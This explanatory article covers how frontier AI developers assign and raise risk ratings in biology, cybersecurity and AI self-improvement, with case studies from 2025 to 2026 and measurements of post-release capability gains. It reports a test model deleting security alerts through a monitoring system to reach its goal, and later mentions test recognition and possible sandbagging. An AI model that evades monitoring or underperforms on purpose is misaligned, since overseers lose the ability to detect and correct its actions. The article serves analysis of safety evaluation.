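# When an AI system's risk rating rises: how capability gains move it from medium to high, and how to detect the change

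## What a risk rating is

A risk rating is the level that an AI developer or outside evaluator gives an AI system in one area of severe harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The best-known ratings come from three companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini). Each publishes a policy that defines its levels and ties protections to them. These policies are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

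A system gets a separate rating in each area of risk. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, at the company's top level for cyberattacks, one level lower for biological and chemical weapons, and below both levels for the ability to speed up AI research.

Companies first wrote these policies voluntarily, but laws have begun to rely on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed twelve of them for the organisation SaferAI, describes the legal position. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give the regulator a framework that meets set criteria.

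### From a feared harm to a rating

Rating a risk starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, how an AI system would help them, and what obstacles they face today. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks an area closely only if it can describe a plausible path to harm on that scale, can measure the abilities involved, and believes that the tools available in 2021 would not have been enough to cause the harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked areas in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria.

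Biology shows how the rest of the chain works. The threat model concerns a "novice", meaning someone with a basic technical background, who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a hypothesis about what stops such a person: laboratory skill, and especially the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that people learn at the bench. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.)

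The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes abilities that require stronger safeguards once a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists such thresholds first among the shared components in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's lower threshold is called High. A model reaches it in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough to let them create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021.

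Testing that description directly would mean helping novices make weapons, so evaluators use proxies. For Astra, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and gave each an indicative threshold, a score it takes as a sign that the model may have met the capability threshold. One test has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. A group of 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%.

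Another of the four tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This refusal-adjusted score is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound. After such adjustments, Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI gave it a precautionary rating of High. A developer gives a precautionary rating when it cannot rule out the higher level but has not shown that the model reaches it. The evidence from the three tests is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI is considering retiring two of them, which it suspects no longer distinguish between strong models.

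All such scores depend on how hard testers work at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Part of this work is building a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that fails a hacking task in a single reply may succeed when it can run code, read the error and try again. Refusals can also hide ability, because developers train their public models to turn down dangerous requests. Evaluators therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. OpenAI aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, but still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving after the test.

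The results then go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. It weighs the quality of the tests along with the scores, rather than applying a score automatically. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a given capability, including refusals, monitoring of users, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside testers may supply evidence, but only groups within OpenAI make the decisions.

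### OpenAI's scale before and after April 2025

The phrase "medium to high" comes from the first version of this framework. OpenAI (2023) set out four levels (low, medium, high and critical) in each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In biology, a medium model gave real help to experts who wanted to create a known threat. A high model extended that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a medium model made skilled attackers more productive, for instance by more than halving the time needed for key tasks. A high model could develop valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human intervention, or carry out such an operation from a detailed plan.

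OpenAI gave each model two scores per area. The pre-mitigation score came from testing the model without protections, including versions tuned for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation score came from the same tests with protections in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. It could therefore deploy a model that scored high without protections but medium with them. The pre-mitigation score determined the security measures, because a thief who copied the model could remove its protections. OpenAI described these levels at the time as speculative.

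In April 2025, OpenAI cut the scale to two thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) briefly defines High capability as capability that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability as capability that could open "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI dropped low and medium because those levels had played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that they had helped people think about how models differ. For OpenAI's systems, a move from "medium to high" now means a move from below High to High.

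In cybersecurity, a model rated High "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. A model rated Critical can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and execute new attack strategies given only a high-level goal. In biology, Critical means enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or carrying out the full engineering of a biological threat through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention.

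Some of the definitions changed between versions while the labels stayed the same. In 2023, a model rated critical for cyber risk had to find zero-day exploits "across all software projects". Since 2025, it has had to find them in "many" critical systems, which is a lower bar. Ratings from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not on the same scale, even when the label matches.

The two sets of rules also treat safeguards differently. Safeguards could lower a model's score under the 2023 rules, but the 2025 rating describes capability alone, so a High model stays High however well OpenAI protects it. OpenAI instead assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release for a High model and already during development for a Critical one. A higher rating raises the requirements but does not forbid release, and OpenAI released Astra at Critical after judging its safeguards strong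 enough.

### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do when someone gets the best performance out of it. Risk is how likely and how bad the harm is, given that capability, the safeguards, the users and the state of the world. The term "risk rating" doesn't distinguish between the two, and OpenAI's "High" rating refers strictly to capability.

An AI system's capability can rise without its risk rating rising. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic called the underlying model the most capable it had ever trained, but kept its own overall assessment of alignment risk (roughly, the danger that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions) at "very low", the same as before. Anthropic qualified this assessment, saying that because Fable 5 was generally available, harm could arise by routes that had not existed before.

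Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two names in that card, are one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Their risks have to be assessed separately, even though a capability test on the underlying model gives the same result for both.

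Risk can also rise when a model's capability does not change. Stelling and colleagues point out that new methods of attack may call for new safeguards on the same model. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capability and weak protections. It reasons that the danger in the world would already have grown, and its own restraint would prevent less of it. It would have to confirm the facts, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

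### The scales side by side

Anthropic began with a series of AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy matched levels of capability to required protections, and that the company committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that structure when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the safety levels only as names for existing protections and instead lists four capability thresholds, none of which is specifically about cyberattacks.

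Two of them, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model can stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 was above CB-1 and below CB-2.

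Google DeepMind builds its policy around Critical Capability Levels, which it reserves for the threats that call for its strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). It applies some protections before a model reaches these levels. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found that the company is still accountable mostly to itself.

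| Developer | Policy in force in late 2026 | Levels | How safeguards enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | A separate report on whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Thresholds for known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Risk Reports every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards |
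| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas | An explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

The rows do not correspond exactly. OpenAI's High in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, since both depend on whether a model helps people with basic training. At higher levels, OpenAI asks whether a model enables an expert to develop something new and highly dangerous, while Anthropic asks whether it replaces the expert.

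The definitions also leave the company to decide how much help is "meaningful" and when a model helps "significantly", so two careful evaluators could read the same results and give different ratings. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks of 2025 on whether they define how much risk the company will accept, and every company got less than 25% of the available marks. The reviewers criticized thresholds that use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Anthropic concedes part of this in its current policy, writing that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

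### How a rating rises

A rating can rise in three ways: a new model enters the same product, an unchanged model gains ability, or evaluators revise their judgement.

The most visible increases in risk rating come from new models. ChatGPT keeps its name and much of its appearance when OpenAI replaces the model inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High in cybersecurity, and its successor, Astra, is rated Critical, so a customer who changed nothing now uses a model with a higher risk rating.

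A model can become more capable without any change to its weights, the numbers that training produced, because a better scaffold or a new set of tools can let it finish tasks that it used to fail. OpenAI's testing rules account for this. They bring an existing model back under the framework if the conditions under which people use it change significantly and the old reports no longer fit. Such changes include letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), publishing its weights or adding major features.

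Evaluators revise their judgement when they learn more about a model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Within a month, after further tests and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI attributes the firmer verdict to the additional evidence, but some development of Astra continued during those weeks, so a change in the model may have contributed.

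Evaluators can also revise the thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit its threat model better, and in July it changed the one for automated research. Such a revision can put a model on the other side of a threshold even though neither the model nor its test scores have changed.

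## Ratings that rose between 2024 and 2026

In February 2025 OpenAI published the system card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes long reports. It rated the model behind the feature Medium in all four areas of the framework then in force. By November 2026 OpenAI had released a model rated High or above in every area it still tracked. The biology rating rose first, in the summer of 2025. The cybersecurity rating rose twice in 2026, and the rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, rose that November.

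| Announced | Model | Area | New level | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protections | Precautionary |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning model (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity | High | Precautionary |
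| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity | Possibly Critical | Precautionary |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity | Critical | Definite |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | AI self-improvement | High | Definite |

### Biology: from medium to High

OpenAI's biology rating had already risen once, from low to medium, in September 2024. GPT-4o, the company's main model that summer, was rated low. The rise came with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI rated it medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company thought the added danger was limited because such experts already know a great deal, and non-experts would still lack the hands-on laboratory skill that a model cannot supply. The full version, o1, got the same rating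 in December 2024.

Deep research also stayed at medium, but OpenAI warned in its card that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon. In April 2025, OpenAI rated its next major reasoning model, o3, below High under the new two-threshold framework. On 18 June 2025, it announced that it expected o3's successors to reach High in biology. OpenAI later cited that announcement as a precedent for how it handled Astra, because in 2025 it had also announced stronger safeguards and wider testing while its models were still approaching the threshold.

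OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after the notice. It combined deep research's browsing with the ability to operate websites and run code. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did the same with the reasoning model in GPT-5 three weeks later. The first High rating came about ten months after the first medium one. OpenAI changed its scale in between, but the ratings are comparable in biology because both versions set the High threshold at helping people with basic training.

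The test results behind the High rating were still mixed half a year after the rating rose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that every model compared beat the expert baseline on virology troubleshooting. On a second troubleshooting test, with 108 questions about faults planted in published laboratory protocols, no model reached 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. Mixed results are roughly what one would expect when a company can neither demonstrate a capability nor rule it out.

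The biology rating has not risen again since. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran separate tests aimed at the Critical threshold. In one, the model had to predict how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at an error score of 9.40, where lower is better, and Astra scored 13.13. A helpful-only model did slightly better at 12.58. OpenAI calls this threshold preliminary. The test is also only an indirect sign of what the model could do with a human pathogen, because the virus doesn't infect humans. OpenAI has started to prepare for models reaching the Critical threshold, and brought 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists together for two days to work out which obstacles and tests matter most at that level.

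### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had faced the same problem eight weeks before ChatGPT agent launched. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never activated before. Its policy at the time required these protections once a model met a threshold much like today's CB-1 (help for people with basic training), but the older threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

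Anthropic said it raised the rating because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 met this threshold, as it had for every earlier model. It had not determined that Opus 4 did meet it. One result behind the decision came from a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The trial was small, and a written plan is far from a weapon, but the trial measured how much the model helped people, which a question-and-answer test can't do.

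The decision applied only to Opus 4. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the lower ASL-2 protections. The Opus 4 rating was precautionary, and Anthropic kept open the option of relaxing that model's protections if further testing showed that it had not passed the threshold.

In February 2025, Anthropic had already written in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3.

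### Cybersecurity: from below High to Critical

The early sign in cybersecurity was a jump in capture-the-flag scores. In these challenges, the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or server and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI gives its models a Linux machine with standard hacking tools, runs each challenge 16 times, and scores the model on whether it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, scored 76% that November.

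OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but said in the model's card that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. On 10 December 2025, it published the two scores side by side and announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that they all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale without being detected. It set a passing threshold on one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because none of the tests involves a well-defended target, so it said only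 that it could not rule out High.

The scores changed less than the new label suggests. On the capture-the-flag test, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first High model, only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, the last model below High. The rise in this score had alarmed OpenAI in December, but the score did not distinguish the two models.

In CVE-Bench, the consistency test, a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models differed by about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. Yet OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model lacked the necessary consistency.

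The clearest gain was on Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated computer networks in which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 (80%), and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight (53%). The gain over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model from November, was smaller. On the 11 scenarios that existed before OpenAI added four for this release, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine.

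OpenAI's case relies on how GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded as much as on how often. In one of the new scenarios, the model had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out its flaw and use it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help. In another scenario, it set off enough alarms that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag. The designers hadn't intended that route, and the model failed the scenario after OpenAI closed it.

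An outside test gave weaker support. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, tried GPT-5.3-Codex on three groups of challenges and compared it with two earlier models.

| Irregular's challenges (average success) | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% |
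| Evasion of defences | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Irregular used different scaffolds for some of these runs, which may account for part of the differences. GPT-5.3-Codex clearly beat its direct predecessor in only one group, and it solved none of the longer challenges in another set, CyScenarioBench. The February evidence justifies a precaution, but it would not have justified stating outright that the model had High capability, and OpenAI did not claim that.

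High soon became the normal level for OpenAI's products, spreading in about five months from one specialist programming model to a whole family of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, covers the first general-purpose model to carry the protections for High cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats all three models of a new family as High: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

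On 7 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that Astra might have Critical capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. The notice came 183 days after the first High rating in cybersecurity and 29 days after the GPT-5.6 card.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI discounted this score because Astra may have seen some of those flaws in its training data. It said it based the rating more on trials against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. OpenAI had told the supervising experts not to give the model any ideas or direction. Astra took 29 hours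 to produce its first successful attack on the browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had stronger protections.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench gives a rough measure of progress since February. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of its challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six out of ten at least once, and Astra nine. The comparison assumes that Irregular kept its challenges and methods much the same, but a rise from zero to nine is hard to explain by a change of scaffold alone. OpenAI's own tests from February could no longer measure such a change, and by September it had retired both the capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because its models had saturated them.

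The 183 days are the time between two announcements, and the models may have gained the abilities on a different schedule. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, so models may not have reached High capability until after February. In that case, the rise from High to Critical took less than 183 days. If OpenAI's earlier tests underestimated GPT-5.2-Codex and it had already reached High, the rise took longer.

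### AI self-improvement: from below High to High in 75 days

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it performs as well as a strong mid-career research engineer. This category is harder to test than the others because the work being tested is OpenAI's own research, and the company has had to change its tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI could still rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex. One of its tests used 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on them than its predecessor, but OpenAI later found that some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions. Another test, which asked models to reproduce code changes from OpenAI's own software, was close to saturation. OpenAI introduced a new set of tests with GPT-5.6 in July, and all three models in that family remained below High.

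GPT-6 Astra took the new tests before its release on 3 September. The most realistic test uses 41 bugs from research experiments at OpenAI that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI judged this a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but below the indicative threshold for High. The company chose debugging partly because it expects progress there to appear before progress in other research skills.

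In another test, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. Astra also beat Sol on this test. OpenAI pointed out that tuning a small training run doesn't show that a model could design and operate a run at the scale of its frontier models. Astra was therefore improving at individual parts of a research engineer's job, but OpenAI remained unconvinced that it could do the whole job.

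OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. It covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but determined that only GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement. It is unusual for models released together to receive different ratings. In July, OpenAI had given the whole GPT-5.6 family the same ratings.

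OpenAI reported that the model meets the High threshold for self-improvement, not just that it "cannot rule out" this, as in the earlier cases. It based the rating on a dedicated group of evaluations, separate from others it ran only for information. The previous model's score of 78% on a debugging test suggests that it may already have been close to the threshold. The test has 41 bugs, each worth about 2.4 percentage points, so a model could pass a threshold somewhat above 78% by fixing a handful more. However, this test alone would not have determined the rating.

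OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had deployed *externally* at this level, so an internal model may have reached it sooner. This possibility matters more for self-improvement than for biology or hacking, because the self-improvement risk begins when a developer's own researchers use the model, even if the public never gets access. The 75 days between the two public releases are therefore only an upper limit on how long OpenAI took to develop a High model after finishing GPT-6 Astra.

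The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the rating unsurprising. He credited OpenAI with admitting the result but doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. He also noted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could hold back, which would make its score too low. This does little to weaken a finding that a model has reached High, but it is more of a problem for biology, where scores on the High-level tests fell slightly and Mowshowitz worried about deliberate underperformance.

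### What the cases have in common

Most of these ratings rose before anyone had shown that the model had the relevant ability. In five of the seven entries in the first table, the developer said only that it could not rule out the higher level. The date of such a rise shows when the developer no longer had enough evidence for a lower rating, which depends on the tests as well as the model. Once every new model passes a test, developers can no longer use that test to justify a lower rating, even for a model that would fail at the real task.

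The two definite findings are the two most recent, and both concern abilities that OpenAI could observe fairly directly. It could watch Astra break into a real browser and give it real bugs from OpenAI's own research. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, but OpenAI's language about biology has still become firmer. It rated GPT-6 Astra High as a precaution in September, and in November it wrote that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold. The test scores had not improved in between, so the new wording may just be shorthand.

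Developers also announced most of the increases in advance. Anthropic's remark about its next model came about three months before it activated ASL-3. OpenAI gave 29 days' notice in biology and 57 days' notice of High in cybersecurity. It also announced that Astra might be Critical, and confirmed the rating 25 days later. Each company was describing models that it was already building and perhaps already testing, so these announcements were not ordinary forecasts. In self-improvement, however, the formal rating arrived with the product. OpenAI published the card on 17 November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives as the launch date.

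Every increase came with a new model. OpenAI assessed Astra twice, both times before release, and the table has no case of a developer raising the rating of a model that customers were already using. OpenAI did rerun some older models in February 2026 for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four of the new Cyber Range scenarios, which supports the decision to leave it below High.

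GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI's main general-purpose reasoning model at the time, is a less clear case. OpenAI did not run it on the four new scenarios, and its published pass rate of 47% is what results if all four count as failures. It passed seven of the 11 scenarios it was run on, or 64%. That is still lower than the other models' rates, but in Irregular's tests it equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in every group of challenges. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but did not raise GPT-5.2 Thinking's rating.

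## How a released system becomes more capable

GPT-5.2 Thinking kept its rating after release, but a released system can still become more capable. Customers use the model's weights together with instructions, tools, software and computing time, and any of these can improve after the developer publishes a rating.

On the day of its release, a hypothetical model can explain a software flaw but can't exploit it. A user writes a better prompt with a worked example, which makes the explanations more precise. Someone gives the model a command line, so it can run its own attack code and read the errors. A scaffold adds notes that carry over when the model's working memory fills up, so it can work for hours. The user pays for more hours, runs 20 copies at once, and later fine-tunes the model on the runs that worked. Finally, the developer releases an updated version under the same name. Only the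 last two steps change the weights, and none of the steps requires repeating the long and expensive first stage of training, which produces the base model.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These improvements are hard to compare because each helps on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If an enhancement raises the test score of a model trained with compute C, then C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′ divided by C, so a gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

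Toolformer, a small language model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. Teaching Toolformer to use them took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use (multiple of the original) |
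|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |

These figures are dated because they describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also narrower than the unit suggests, since more training compute improves a model at almost everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Readers can't multiply the rows together to get a combined gain, because nobody knew how much the enhancements would add to one another.

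In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking improved models by a factor of roughly 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. One of its comparisons was between o1 and GPT-4o, which Epoch AI considers o1's likely predecessor. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. If that is right, the first increase in OpenAI's biology rating, from low to medium with o1, came from new training on top of an old base. For Anthropic's models, Epoch AI attributed about half the gain to the training and half to longer thinking, which customers can buy without any change to the weights.

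*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements of this kind make models about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model in use for two years would become about nine times as efficient. That figure is probably too high for any one model, because developers build many of the improvements into the training of its successors.

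### Scaffolds, tools and teams of agents

More recent measurements on fixed models differ on how much scaffolds matter. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models and found that, in the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the same change raised some models' scores and lowered others'. They compared everything with one general-purpose scaffold, however, and some of the specialised scaffolds may work well only on their own tests.

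Other comparisons found that the choice of scaffold had little effect on ability. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, it changed the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but the success rate by no more than eight percentage points. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial programming scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead in about half of the samples (50.7%) with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

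*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, October 2026) helps explain the disagreement. The researchers added one component at a time to the same model and tested it on machine-learning competitions. By far the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself. Adding more elaborate components after that brought no significant improvement.

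Teams of agents did no better than a single agent, which won a medal in 55.7% of its attempts. When the researchers encouraged it to delegate work to helpers, the rate was 45.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Three agents that could message one another won a medal in 33.3% of attempts, but they shared one graphics processor and one 24-hour limit. Someone who can rent a machine for each agent, or whose task divides easily into parts, could get better results from a team.

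Weaker models tend to gain more from scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes scaffolds that other AI models built for the small GPT-5.4-mini. All of them improved the model's accuracy, and some helped more than switching to a stronger model with no scaffold would have. The updates that matter most to watch for are therefore those that give a model something basic it lacked, such as a command line. Replacing a strong model's scaffold with a more sophisticated one will usually change its costs more than its abilities.

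### More computing per task

The clearest gains on fixed models come from letting them work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the time horizon of the best current models on hacking tasks from roughly two hours to 14 hours. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

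Ordinary people can afford such budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. Returns diminish, since each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Even so, AISI warns that a hypothetical model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

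Larger token budgets help much more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget on a set of hard mathematics problems from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and scores rose by 11.7 points on average. On a test of medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. According to AISI, the difference arises because extra computing helps where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. If so, larger budgets should raise cybersecurity ratings sooner than ratings that depend mostly on knowledge. However, McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold, and a better one might produce gains in medicine too.

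### Twenty tries at the same task

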